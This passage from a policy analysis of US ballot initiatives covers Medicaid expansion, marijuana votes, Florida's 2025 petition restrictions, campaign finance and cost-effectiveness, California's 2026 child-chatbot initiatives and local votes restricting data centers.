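Jonathan Small, president of the conservative think tank Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs, wrote in Tulsa Today that the shortfall was "due largely to the expansion". The agency's figures make that look doubtful, although the $42 million covers only new growth, not what the state was already paying. Small also argued that the program puts young men who could work ahead of frail women and children.

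In 2026, Oklahoma's Republican leaders tried to put a proposal before voters that would move the Medicaid expansion into ordinary law if the federal share of its cost fell below 90%. The proposal would also have removed the ban on extra eligibility restrictions. Senate leader Lonnie Paxton said, "we just want to manage it better." Medical providers objected, crediting the expansion with better maternal health and access to addiction treatment. Democrats and members of the Freedom Caucus, a group of far-right legislators, blocked the proposal, but Paxton hopes to try again in 2027. A proposal to loosen Missouri's amendment also failed to reach voters.

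Proposing a policy as a constitutional amendment can also lose votes. North Dakota's free school meals amendment narrowly lost in 2026. Orledge and Achterling report in *School meals focus shifts to North Dakota Legislature after Measure 2 defeat* that LaurieBeth Hager, a Democratic legislator who supported the amendment, said its constitutional form had probably scared off people who liked the policy. She planned to introduce the policy as an ordinary bill. The measure would have cost at least $124 million every two years, so critics had reason to worry about lean budgets.

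### South Dakota's Amendment C

Changing the rules can stop many future initiatives at once. South Dakota's legislators tried this with Amendment C, which would have required 60% of the vote for any measure that raised taxes or committed the state to spending $10 million or more within five years. Supporters said that spending that much taxpayer money should require broader agreement among voters.

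Medicaid expansion would have cost enough to require the higher share of the vote. Lee Schoenbeck, a Republican leader in the state senate, acknowledged that legislators had put the rule on the June 2022 primary ballot so that it could apply to the Medicaid vote in November. About 67% of voters rejected the rule, which allowed the expansion to pass.

### Florida's 2025 petition law

Florida's legislators could pass HB 1205 without voter approval because it changed how campaigns collect signatures, not how many votes a measure needs. Besides the registration and residency rules and the ten-day deadline, the law made it a felony for a collector to fill in missing information on a petition. A campaign can be fined $50,000 each time it lets an ineligible person handle petitions. The law also stopped election offices from processing petitions between July and September 2025, as Jacksonville Today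 (2025) reported.

Florida campaigns also had to pay more to have signatures checked. The average fee had been about 87 cents a petition, but in the three largest counties it rose to more than $3.77 on average, according to Common Dreams' *No Ballot Measures Qualified in Florida This Year* (2026), an opinion piece against the law. If every county charged $3.77, checking 1.4 million petitions would cost about $5.3 million, compared with $1.2 million at the old average fee.

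None of the 22 initiatives aimed at the 2026 ballot qualified. WUWF's *Proposed constitutional amendments fail to gain ballot access* (2026) gives the state's counts for the two best-known campaigns:

| Campaign | Validated signatures | Share of the 880,062 needed |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Decides Healthcare (Medicaid) | 75,855 | 9% |
| Smart & Safe Florida (marijuana) | 783,592 | 89% |

The Medicaid group had stopped trying for the 2026 ballot and had submitted only 90,250 signatures, so the Medicaid figure doesn't measure how many a full campaign could collect under the law. Smart & Safe Florida said it had submitted 1.4 million signatures and that the state had stopped counting too early.

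If both of the marijuana campaign's numbers are right, officials had validated 56% of its signatures, well below the national average of 78.7%. Either side could cite the low rate in its favor. Attorney General James Uthmeier blamed "numerous cases of fraudulent petitions" and was investigating the campaign and its contractors. The campaign disputed the state's reasons for rejecting signatures.

Officials gave fraud as the main reason for the law. WPTV's *Trial begins over Florida law that left 2026 ballot without citizen initiatives* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Cord Byrd said his office was still finding "massive amounts" of it under the new rules. Governor DeSantis said paying people to produce petitions encouraged them to forge names. Fraud by paid collectors is a known problem in many states, but it doesn't obviously justify a three-month halt in counting valid signatures.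 Democrats and the campaigns thought legislators wanted to prevent another close vote like those on abortion and marijuana in 2024.

Florida Decides Healthcare and other groups sued. Judge Mark Walker blocked parts of the law in July 2025, but an appeals court reversed his order on out-of-state collectors by two to one, according to Ballot Access News' *U.S. District Court Upholds Many Severe Florida Restrictions on the Initiative Process*. After a full trial, Walker ruled for the state on April 30, 2026.

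The judge who upheld the law didn't seem to like it. News From The States' *Federal judge upholds Florida’s citizen initiative restrictions* (2026) quotes him as calling the initiative process "virtually dead" except for controversial issues that can attract tens of millions of dollars. But he found that some of the groups lacked standing to challenge certain provisions and that their other complaints were about policy, not constitutional rights. The Medicaid campaign said it was considering an appeal. Trulieve could pay for another marijuana petition, but it's hard to see who would pay for one on Medicaid.

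### The November 2026 votes

South Dakota's Amendment I gave voters a chance to weaken an expansion they had approved four years earlier. It would have ended the constitutional requirement to cover the expansion group if the federal share of the cost fell below 90%. The legislature had put it on the ballot by votes of 59 to 7 in the House and 31 to 3 in the Senate.

The case for the amendment was mostly financial. *Washington's Trigger, Not Ours*, an essay by Roetman supporting it, says the state's share had grown from $16 million in the first year to $34 million by 2026. The sponsors estimated that each further ten percentage points of the cost would add about $36 million a year, which fits the $34 million the state was paying for its 10%. At the rate for ordinary Medicaid patients, South Dakota would owe well over $100 million more.

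The official summary for voters said that the measure "ends the expanded Medicaid coverage" if the federal share dropped. The Downballot reported that the sponsors called this inaccurate, even though a fellow Republican, Attorney General Marty Jackley, had written it. By Roetman's account of the text, the sponsors were partly right, because legislators could have chosen to continue coverage. But people on Medicaid would have lost their guarantee of coverage just when covering them became most expensive.

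About 56% of voters rejected Amendment I, almost exactly the share that had approved expansion in 2022. They had a say because expansion was in the state constitution. Utah's legislature passed a similar trigger in March 2026 as an ordinary law, without asking voters. Ten states now have such laws, according to Mother Jones' *Red states are prepping more Medicaid cuts if Republicans keep Congress* (2026).

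Massachusetts voters chose to keep legal marijuana sales ten years after approving them, with 74.4% against repeal in the count given by Seyfarth Shaw's *The Week In Weed* (2026). Question 8 would have ended licensed sales and home growing from 2028 but left medical marijuana and limited possession legal. Smart Approaches to Marijuana's political arm gave over $3.7 million, more than half of the roughly $6.5 million both sides spent, High Times reported.

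Only 53.7% had voted for legalization in 2016, so many former opponents must have accepted it or at least not wanted to close the shops. Kevin Sabet, who leads the repeal group, called the result "a pyrrhic victory for the industry" and said that Maine would be next.

In Idaho, where marijuana is illegal even for patients, legislators proposed HJR 4, a constitutional amendment to let only the legislature legalize marijuana. Supporters didn't want well-funded outside groups to legalize it by petition. About 68% of voters rejected the amendment. Paul Armentano of NORML said the proposal "wasn't anti-marijuana; it was anti-democracy." The result doesn't show that Idahoans want legal marijuana, and a petition to legalize medical marijuana had failed to collect enough signatures that year.

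Voters in both Dakotas also rejected a 60% threshold for constitutional amendments, whether proposed by petition or by the legislature. Supporters objected to national groups' money and argued that a constitution should be harder to change than an ordinary law. Opponents said the change would let 41% of voters overrule the rest. South Dakotans had already rejected Amendment C and, in 2018, a 55% threshold.

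Voters approved 17 of 39 proposals to tighten the initiative process between 2000 and August 2026, by Edwards' count. North Dakotans approved a single-subject rule for constitutional amendments in June 2026, five months before they rejected the 60% threshold. South Dakota's marijuana amendment was struck down under a similar rule, even though such rules sound much milder than a 60% threshold.

Missouri's voters went furthest in protecting initiatives when they passed Amendment 6. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins had rejected the petition in August, though its backers had submitted more than 330,000 signatures, according to Hancock (2026), in *Missouri secretary of state sued for rejecting amendment limiting changes to voter-passed*. The measure reached the ballot after they sued.

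Missouri legislators now need 80% support even to ask voters to change or repeal an initiative approved since 2010 (KCUR, *Missouri lawmakers keep overturning voter-passed ballot items. Amendment could stop that*, 2026). The rule covers the Medicaid amendment and also protects new statutes, so organizers have less need to write policy into the constitution. Workers' groups hope to bring back paid sick leave (Ujiyediin, *Missouri workers group has big ballot plans now that lawmakers can’t overturn*, December 2026). A serious drawback of the rule is that a fifth of legislators could block the repair of a badly written law unless somebody pays for another petition.

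### How many wins are still in force

All seven Medicaid expansions that voters approved are in force as of December 2026.

| State | Form | Time from vote to full coverage | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Statute | 14 months | Governor refused until he left office |
| Idaho | Statute | 14 months | Legislature passed a work requirement in 2019, which never took effect |
| Nebraska | Statute | 23 months | State delayed the start and gave some enrollees fewer benefits for a year |
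| Utah | Statute | 14 months | Legislature replaced the measure, then had to expand fully |
| Oklahoma | Amendment | 12 months | Legislators failed to put a change on the 2026 ballot |
| Missouri | Amendment | 12 months | Legislature refused funding until the court ruled |
| South Dakota | Amendment | 8 months | Legislature won voters' approval for a work requirement in 2024, but not for the funding trigger in 2026 |

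People got coverage sooner under the amendments than under the statutes. This may be partly because the amendments set a start date, which a statute could also do. Officials in the later states also had other states' programs to copy.

Voters approved marijuana for adult use 17 times between 2012 and 2023, counting Washington, D.C., and the two measures that legislatures referred. All of those laws except South Dakota's are still in force, but lawmakers have changed or limited some of them. Massachusetts legislators raised the tax in 2017, Ohio legislators tightened their state's law in 2025, and Congress still prevents Washington, D.C., from licensing shops.

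The medical measures, including Arizona's first attempt in 1996, have had more trouble. Courts struck down Mississippi's 2020 initiative in a ruling that also ended the state's initiative process. Mississippi's legislature passed a medical marijuana law less than a year later, so patients still got access.

The Medicaid expansions that voters approved will be subject to a national work requirement. Congress passed it in 2025, and states generally have to enforce it from January 2027. The constitutions of Missouri and Oklahoma ban extra conditions on the expansion group, but federal law overrides those bans. South Dakota's voters had already loosened their similar ban in 2024 to allow a work requirement.

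## How much of the success was due to the programs and their money?

Most of the wins have lasted, but that doesn't show that the programs caused them. Organisers pick popular measures in states they think they can win, so they should win often even if their campaigns don't change anybody's mind.

Suppose that half of all possible measures have a 90% chance of passing and the other half have a 30% chance. Voters would pass 60% of them overall. A group that backed only measures from the first half would win 90% of the time, even if it persuaded no one.

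### Win rates compared with other initiatives

| Measures | Votes | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citizen-initiated measures, 2010–2019 | 326 | 161 | 49% |
| All citizen-initiated measures, 2020–2024 | 141 | 81 | 57% |
| Adult-use marijuana initiatives, 2010–2024 | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| Medicaid expansion, 2017–2022 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Wage measures backed by the Fairness Project, 2016–2024 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

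The first two rows come from Ballotpedia's *Initiative frequency and success throughout the decades* and include petitions to overturn a law. Marijuana initiatives did about as well as other initiatives, although their supporters usually had much more money than their opponents.

The Medicaid and wage campaigns did far better. The Fairness Project also won nine of 11 campaigns in the 2023–24 cycle, compared with the 27 of 55 initiatives (49%) that voters approved in 2024, by Ballotpedia's count. But two of the nine wins came from defeating other people's proposals rather than passing a law.

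Voters approved all 15 statewide minimum-wage increases put to them between 1998 and 2014, before the Fairness Project existed, so the project's nine wins are roughly what one would expect from the issue's popularity alone. Since 2016 voters have also decided five wage measures that the project doesn't seem to have backed, and three of them lost. The project's help may have made the difference, but so may its choice of measures. The three that lost were an $18 minimum, an increase only for tipped workers, and a measure that a governor put on a primary ballot. An organisation with good polling might have stayed away from at least the first two.

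### Drives that never reached a vote

Win rates usually leave out drives that end before the vote. In its 2020 profile of ballot initiatives, Rethink Priorities reported that 22 of the 49 animal welfare measures since 2008 on Ballotpedia's list missed the ballot because they didn't have enough valid signatures. Those 22 were 64.7% of all the measures that missed the ballot, so about 34 missed it and about 15 reached voters. Even if all of those passed, fewer than a third of the attempts succeeded.

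The Medicaid record also looks worse when it includes the drives and plans mentioned earlier that came to nothing.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide votes only | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| Votes, plus the Fairness Project's plans for Mississippi and Florida after 2020 | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| All of the above, plus Montana and Ohio in 2014, Missouri in 2018 and Florida in 2026 | 14 | 7 | 50% |

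The last row somewhat understates the programs' success. The Fairness Project didn't exist in 2014, Missouri's organizers came back and won in 2020, and Montana and Ohio expanded Medicaid without a popular vote. The rate for initiatives in general would also fall if it included abandoned drives, so the 50% isn't comparable with the 57% in the first table.

Not every missing vote is a failure, either, as California's withdrawn $15 wage initiative shows.

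### Money for the petition

The programs' money probably made the most difference at qualification. If a petition falls short, it doesn't matter how popular the policy is.

In 2020, sponsors spent an average of $2.1 million to qualify a measure, the highest in a decade according to a Ballotpedia newsletter (Beaudoin, 2020). That is a lot for a local group but a fairly small part of the budget for a full campaign. In 2018, the average petition cost about $1.1 million, and supporters of the average initiative on the ballot raised $7.6 million, according to Rethink Priorities. So a donor could put a question to voters for about a seventh of what supporters raised on average.

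California's 1996 medical marijuana measure faced almost no funded opposition and would probably have passed with a much smaller advertising budget. But it might not have reached the ballot without the professional help that Soros, Lewis and Sperling paid for.

The Fairness Project can claim some credit for Idaho's Medicaid petition but hardly any for Maine's, which volunteers completed at almost no cost.

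### Money for the campaign

It's harder to tell what advertising and mail achieve once a measure is on the ballot. Researchers used to compare each side's spending with the result, and often concluded that money spent against a measure works better than money spent for it.

*Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2011) argued that this comparison is misleading because supporters spend more on measures that are likely to fail. If sponsors spend little on safe measures and heavily on struggling ones, their money will look useless even when it wins votes.

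Rogers and Middleton (2012), in *Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?*, describe a randomized experiment from Oregon's 2008 general election that avoids the problem. They worked with Defend Oregon, a political action committee already planning to mail voting guides to most households in the state. It took positions on 12 measures, supporting four.

The researchers randomly chose 500 precincts to receive the guides and 200 to receive none, then compared the official results. About 321,000 registered voters lived in these precincts. The average targeted household got 1.2 guides, and the committee sent different versions to different voters. Households it expected to be conservative, for example, got a guide about government waste and taxes.

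The guides moved the vote in the intended direction on ten of the 12 measures. The other two were uncontested, and the guides gave them little space. On two of those ten, the shift was bigger than the margin of defeat, so both would probably have passed if Defend Oregon hadn't opposed them.

Rogers and Middleton found no effect on turnout or on the number of people who skipped the questions, so the guides seem to have changed how people voted rather than who voted. They also found no sign that opposing a measure was easier than supporting one.

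This is the best evidence that donors can change the outcome of a vote. Seven donors, who gave between $600,000 and $5.3 million each, supplied 80% of Defend Oregon's budget that year. But a mailed guide might matter most to people who face a dozen unfamiliar questions. It's less clear that another mailing would change many votes on Medicaid or marijuana, on which many voters already have an opinion. And a shift large enough to decide a close vote wouldn't be enough to pass a measure that is 20 points behind.

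### Expensive losses and cheap wins

Several of the expensive losses were marijuana campaigns. Supporters had six times as much money as their opponents in Arkansas in 2022 and got 44% of the vote. In Oklahoma the next year, they had 18 times as much and got 38%. Trulieve's $144.6 million in Florida wasn't enough to reach 60%.

Washington State's carbon tax initiative lost 57% to 43% in 2018, although its supporters raised more than $16 million, including $1 million from Bill Gates. Opponents raised $31.5 million. A new carbon tax would have been hard to pass anyway, so the loss is not clear evidence of the power of opposition money.

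At the other extreme, a group in Denver spent $47,000 on an initiative to decriminalize psilocybin mushrooms in 2019, and it passed. It was a city vote, so the group didn't need a statewide petition or advertising. Nebraska's Medicaid campaign won a statewide vote cheaply, for about $3 million.

We can't tell from any of these cases how the vote would have gone with a different budget. But they suggest that a large financial advantage can't make voters accept a policy that most of them dislike.

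### California's Proposition 40

In 2026, very rich opponents helped defeat a California measure sponsored by SEIU-UHW, the union that started the Fairness Project. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, mainly to replace federal money for health care. About 200 people would have owed it. An early poll found 55% support, but the measure lost by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Common Dreams (2026).

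Common Dreams, citing CalMatters, reported that billionaires gave the opposition about $378.4 million. That sum is roughly 11 times the $33.5 million that supporters raised, and more than four times what the Fairness Project took in during its first ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) puts the opposition's total at over half a billion dollars, including the money for two countermeasures. The lower figure covers only billionaires' contributions, which may explain part of the gap.

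Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $130 million. His former colleague Eric Schmidt and the investor John Doerr each gave more than $40 million. These are huge sums for a ballot measure but not for the people who would have paid the tax, since somebody with $10 billion would have owed $500 million.

Propositions 41 and 42 were countermeasures, and either would have cancelled the tax if it got more votes than Proposition 40. Voters rejected Proposition 41 but approved Proposition 42, which campaigners had presented as protection for ordinary people's savings and home equity. Proposition 42 had 54.3% in early returns. If it finished near that, Proposition 40 would have needed about 54% to take effect, rather than a simple majority.

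The billionaires' money may not have decided the result. In *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, Riquelmy reports that James Adams, a political scientist at UC Davis, thought the measure probably didn't fail because of the advertising. He blamed a divided Democratic Party that sent voters mixed signals. Kimberly Nalder, a political scientist at Sacramento State, also considered the division a major factor, because people look for cues when a proposition is complicated.

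The party was divided. Bernie Sanders supported the tax, while Governor Gavin Newsom, his elected successor Xavier Becerra and most big-city mayors opposed it. The California Teachers Association, the state NAACP and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates also opposed it. Almost every major newspaper in the state recommended a no vote.

There is some evidence that the advertising mattered too. Proposition 3, on the same ballot, made an existing income tax on high earners permanent. Labor was united behind the measure and hadn't expected to spend much on it, because it had little opposition. But Tia Orr, who directs SEIU California, told the Los Angeles Times that the ads against the billionaire tax "continued to force the numbers to go down". Unions and their allies spent about $80 million to rescue Proposition 3, which passed.

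Division among Democrats over the billionaire tax doesn't easily explain why support fell for a separate tax that labor agreed on. Orr relied on the campaign's polling and had to justify a large bill, so her account isn't conclusive.

Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, may also have started with too little support. South Dakota's Medicaid measure lost about six points between an early poll and the vote, even though it faced nothing like the opposition campaign in California. The same drop would have taken the billionaire tax from 55% to 49%, and its support fell by about eight points. California's voters had approved only 35% of the initiatives put to them through 2021, according to the Initiative and Referendum Institute's *Overview of Initiative Use, 1900-2021* (2022), so 55% in an early poll was not a comfortable lead.

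The opposition's advertising probably lost Proposition 40 some votes, perhaps enough to decide the result, but the measure would have struggled to pass even if its opponents had spent a tenth as much. The union plans to try again in 2028.

The spending was also a reaction to the policy. Rick Hasen, a law professor at UCLA, warned against drawing general conclusions about ballot measures from a proposal aimed at "literally the wealthiest people in California". Altria had reacted in much the same way to Montana's tobacco tax. A program that avoids such opponents may win more often, but its win rate is then weak evidence of how well it would do against them.

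### Would the states have expanded Medicaid anyway?

Of the 19 states that hadn't expanded Medicaid by January 2017, ten had an initiative process at the time and nine didn't, which allows a rough comparison.

| States that had not expanded by January 2017 | Number | Expanded by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With an initiative process | 10 | 7, all by popular vote |
| Without one | 9 | 2, both through the legislature |

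The two legislatures were Virginia's, in 2018, and North Carolina's, in 2023. If the states with initiatives had expanded at the same rate as the others, only about two of the ten would have done so. By this estimate, about five states have expanded Medicaid because their citizens could vote on it.

That is probably too high, because seven of the nine states without initiatives are in the South, where resistance to expansion has been especially strong. Maine would almost certainly have expanded soon after Janet Mills became governor in January 2019, because legislators could have sent her a new bill within months. Utah had already passed a smaller expansion before its vote, so some people there might have gained coverage anyway.

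In Missouri, Oklahoma and South Dakota, it's much harder to imagine the legislature agreeing to expand Medicaid. Leaders in all three states have tried to weaken the expansion since it passed.

The comparison measures the effect of having a ballot process, not the effect of the Fairness Project, since somebody else might have paid for the campaigns. The project supplied 93% of the supporters' money in Utah and 57% in Nebraska, so those campaigns would have been very different without it. Its share was 39% in Maine, 24% in Idaho and 5% in Montana, where hospitals paid for most of the campaign. Hospitals in the other states also stood to gain from expansion and could perhaps have given more, but the project offered money and experienced staff early, when local groups had little of either.

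The ballot wins don't seem to have put much pressure on other legislatures. Voters have approved Medicaid expansion in seven states, most of them Republican. North Carolina has since followed, but Texas, Tennessee and the other Southern holdouts still haven't.

### Did the marijuana votes change other states?

Legislatures did follow voters on marijuana. Voters in eight states had legalized adult use before Vermont's legislature became the first to do so, in 2018. Illinois followed in 2019 and New York in 2021. By November 2024, nine of the 24 states with legal adult use had legalized it through the legislature alone.

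None of those nine states has an initiative process that campaigners could have used, so ballot programs can only have affected them indirectly. Legislators could see that other states were collecting taxes from licensed shops without obvious disaster, and they had working laws to copy. The order of events fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which public opinion changed everywhere and states with initiatives responded first because voters didn't have to wait for politicians.

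In Gallup's polls, national support for legalizing cannabis rose from 12% in 1969 to 70%, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2024. Pew's polls had already found a majority by 2013, before the first legal shops opened in Colorado, so legal sales can't have caused the rise up to that point.

Medical marijuana might have helped build support for legalization. Ira Glasser, who led the American Civil Liberties Union at the time of the early campaigns, said people were using it "and the world did not collapse". Partly because of the campaigns, middle-aged patients with chronic pain became a common image of the marijuana user. But support was also growing as younger people replaced older ones, and it is hard to separate the two effects using polls.

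The ballot programs probably brought cannabis legalization forward by several years in states where it would have happened anyway. That may still be a large effect, since legislators can lag far behind public opinion. By late 2024, 26 states had not legalized adult use, even though national support was 70%.

### Laws passed to avoid a vote

A count of ballot wins can also understate what initiatives achieve. The economist John Matsusaka, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, argues that much of the effect of initiatives comes from legislators changing policy because they fear a proposition.

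Researchers projected that 63% of Ohio voters would support cage limits like those California had passed in 2008. Ohio's egg and pork producers agreed to higher welfare standards without a vote, apparently to avoid losing one and to get better terms.

In Zurich, the Effective Altruism Foundation qualified an initiative to raise the city's foreign aid budget from about $2.5 million a year to $87 million. It withdrew the proposal in exchange for a compromise of about $8 million, which 70% of voters approved in 2019. The threat of the larger initiative led the city to triple its aid, though the increase was less than a tenth of what the sponsors had asked for.

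Threatening a ballot initiative can also backfire. In 2014, Missouri's legislators put a "right to farm" amendment on the ballot, arguably to protect the livestock industry from future initiatives. Voters narrowly approved it, and anyone who wants cage limits there may first have to repeal it.

### The cost per person covered in Nebraska

Nebraska's supporters raised $2.97 million for an expansion that would cover about 90,000 people, or $33 per person. Some of those people would have had other insurance. If two-thirds would otherwise have been uninsured, which is only an assumption, the campaign cost about $50 for each newly insured person.

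The campaign's value depends on how long Nebraska would have refused to expand Medicaid without it. Coverage began in October 2020. If legislators had been about to approve expansion anyway, the vote might have gained one year of coverage. If Nebraska would still be refusing now, as neighboring Kansas is, the vote has already gained about six years. Ten years is a reasonable high estimate.

| Years of coverage gained | Cost per newly insured person per year | Cost if half of all attempts fail |
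|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $99 |
| 6 | $8 | $17 |
| 10 | $5 | $10 |

The last column uses the 50% success rate that includes abandoned Medicaid drives. It counts each failed attempt at the cost of a full campaign, which overstates the cost of drives that end early. On the other hand, the figures leave out volunteers' time and some of the Fairness Project's staff costs. The national work requirement that starts in January 2027 will probably reduce coverage in the later years.

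Nebraska's campaign also won with no organised spending against it, so using it as the example makes the program look better. Supporters in the first five Medicaid states raised about $21 million, nearly half of it for the losing campaign in Montana. That total comes to $51 to $57 for each of the 372,000 to 410,000 people expected to gain eligibility in the other four states, compared with $33 in Nebraska.

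These are costs to the campaign's donors, and taxpayers pay far more. Nebraska expected its share of the expansion to cost $50 to $60 million a year. If the state's share was a tenth of the total, the coverage cost about $5,600 to $6,700 per person per year. A small donation led to a large amount of public spending, so it was a good use of money only if the coverage is worth what the public pays for it.

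Rethink Priorities didn't estimate cost-effectiveness in its 2020 profile, and said it wasn't yet possible to tell how much effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money) should pursue ballot initiatives. In a 2023 study, it estimated the cost-effectiveness of four animal welfare initiatives, including California's Proposition 12 on farm animals. All four had passed, so a donor using these estimates would still need to allow for the chance of losing.

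Peter Hurford, who co-wrote the 2020 profile, later became more cautious. In a comment on the profile, he said he was wary of launching initiatives without strong coordination, because a badly planned one could do harm or crowd out a better one.

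## What AI measures have voters or petitioners taken up so far?

Apparently no state had voted directly on AI safety by the end of 2026. The closest attempt was a California initiative on children and chatbots, which its sponsors shelved before it reached the ballot. Voters decided dozens of local measures on data centers, which house the servers AI companies depend on, and almost always chose to restrict the centers.

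### The California chatbot initiatives

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and lobbies on children's safety, co-sponsored a 2025 California bill to regulate children's use of chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and other technology groups opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, and Common Sense filed a ballot initiative on the same subject within weeks.

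The initiative would have made the state assess AI products and identify those that were "unacceptable" for children, according to Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*. It would also have banned smartphones in schools, kept minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, and let families sue AI companies. The state's legislative analyst expected enforcement to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, though fees on the industry might cover some or all of that.

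In December OpenAI backed a rival initiative that largely copied a chatbot law Newsom had just signed. That law requires companion chatbots to follow a protocol when users express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Under the terms of both initiatives, the one with more yes votes would prevail, according to CalMatters, a California news site. OpenAI could therefore have defeated the stricter proposal even if voters approved both, much as the opponents of Proposition 40 tried to do with their countermeasures.

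Steve Padilla, the Democratic state senator who wrote the chatbot law, said OpenAI's initiative was "cynically designed to hijack my legislation". He objected that putting the law to a popular vote would make it very hard to strengthen later.

The two sides merged their proposals on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), it would have required companies to:

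- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone under 18
- offer parental controls and alert parents to signs of self-harm
- stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children or making them emotionally dependent
- end advertising aimed at children, and get parents' consent before selling or sharing children's data
- assess the risks to children every year and undergo independent safety audits.

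The merged version dropped the smartphone ban and the rule keeping minors off sexually explicit chatbots, though companies would still have needed safeguards against showing minors such material. It also dropped the proposed right for families to sue. Instead, the state attorney general would have enforced the act through investigations and financial penalties, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*.

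This deal gave Common Sense a rich partner and several protections that OpenAI's first proposal lacked. OpenAI avoided a campaign against a children's charity and the prospect of lawsuits under the new law.

The two sides planned to set up a joint campaign organisation and start gathering signatures in early February, according to a news story reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. At $15 per required signature, the petition would have cost about $8.2 million for a statute or $13.1 million for a constitutional amendment. Technology companies have spent far more on a ballot measure. In 2020, Uber, DoorDash and other gig companies spent $200 million on a successful California initiative that exempted them from giving their drivers full employment benefits, according to CalMatters.

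Sources disagree about whether the measure was a constitutional amendment or a statute. CalMatters called it a constitutional amendment needing 874,641 signatures, while Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* lists it as a statute needing 546,651. Critics said legislators could have changed it by a two-thirds vote, which fits a statute better.

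### Objections to the merged act, and its withdrawal

Two sponsors of California laws on AI and deepfakes, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to legislators opposing the merged act. They argued that its definition of "severe harms" was too narrow because it left out mental or emotional distress caused by chatbots, and that the act would exempt AI companies from stronger protections in existing law, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

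John Bennett, CITED's initiative director, also complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone, without the groups that had worked with it on legislation. He found the strategy odd because sponsors usually start with a very strong initiative and use it to bargain with legislators. He also worried that the two-thirds rule would prevent legislators from fixing the law as new dangers appeared. That is a serious concern for a law on chatbots, which change far faster than Medicaid eligibility rules.

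More than two dozen organisations, including the AI policy group Encode AI and the Center for Humane Technology, later asked OpenAI to dissolve its ballot committee and leave the matter to legislators. Common Sense answered the earlier letter by saying its measure would be the country's strongest AI safety law for young people, whether voters or legislators passed it. Its reply didn't address the specific complaints about definitions and lawsuits.

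The sponsors had been open to passing a bill instead from the start. James Steyer, Common Sense's chief executive, said in January that a quick bill would "save us a lot of money", and he expected legislators to propose one very soon. The campaign also had little time. If signature gathering began in early February, it would have had about ten weeks until April 17, the secretary of state's suggested deadline for submitting petitions. At the average validity rate, the campaign would have had to collect nearly 10,000 signatures a day to meet even the lower signature requirement.

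By late March the sponsors had shelved the ballot measure. On March 26 Common Sense Media endorsed new chatbot legislation from Padilla and two Assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks (*Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids*, 2026). Bauer-Kahan had written the bill that Newsom vetoed. The petition may have put pressure on OpenAI and the legislature, but its effect is hard to judge because legislators were already working on the subject.

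### Other California proposals

Three more AI initiatives were pending in California in December 2025. Alexander Oldham of Point Richmond had filed two of them, the California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act and the California AI Worker Protection Act. Wolffe said they would hold AI companies to certain standards and give workers a share of the benefits.

Poornima Ramarao filed the third measure, which aimed to reverse OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit into a more conventional company. Her son, Suchir Balaji, had worked at OpenAI and publicly criticised its use of copyrighted material.

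In January, CalMatters described proposals that went much further than the chatbot measures. One would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of an AI model if its members suspected a catastrophic risk to Californians. Two others would have required nonprofits that restructured as companies to dedicate all their assets to the public benefit. Each would also have created a commission that could shut down AI models, and one would have let its commission revoke the conversions.

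These were the only proposals that dealt with catastrophic risk, and none seems to have reached the ballot. The attorney general had until the first week of February to give the December filings a title and summary, so their sponsors faced the same ten-week rush as OpenAI and Common Sense, but apparently had no major donor. Their failure to qualify is therefore very weak evidence of whether voters would have approved them.

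No other state appears to have put an AI measure on its November ballot. KIOS's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures, from abortion to LGBTQ rights*, an NPR roundup of November's statewide measures, mentions AI as a ballot subject, but its only examples are local votes on data centers.

### The data center votes

The local votes began in April 2026 in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city with a large data center project. Residents petitioned to require voter approval before the city could create a tax district worth or costing more than $10 million. Cities often use these districts to help pay for big developments. Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* that supporters saw the vote as a possible model for other towns.

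In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, permanently banned data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. A developer had proposed a 50-megawatt data center there that would have brought the city about $5 million a year in taxes, but dropped the plan.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, counted 27 approved measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The other 13 of the 40 were presumably rejections of rezonings and similar steps that would have helped developers.

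| Place | Month | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April | Voter approval for tax districts above $10 million | 66% yes |
| Monterey Park, California | June | Permanent ban | 88% yes |
| Trenton, Ohio | November | Ban above 25 megawatts | Passed |
| Hubbard, Ohio | November | Ban on all sizes, including conversions of existing buildings | Passed |
| A Kansas community | November | Ten-year ban on centers using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed |
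| Harwood, North Dakota | November | Extra review of industrial projects | About 75% no |

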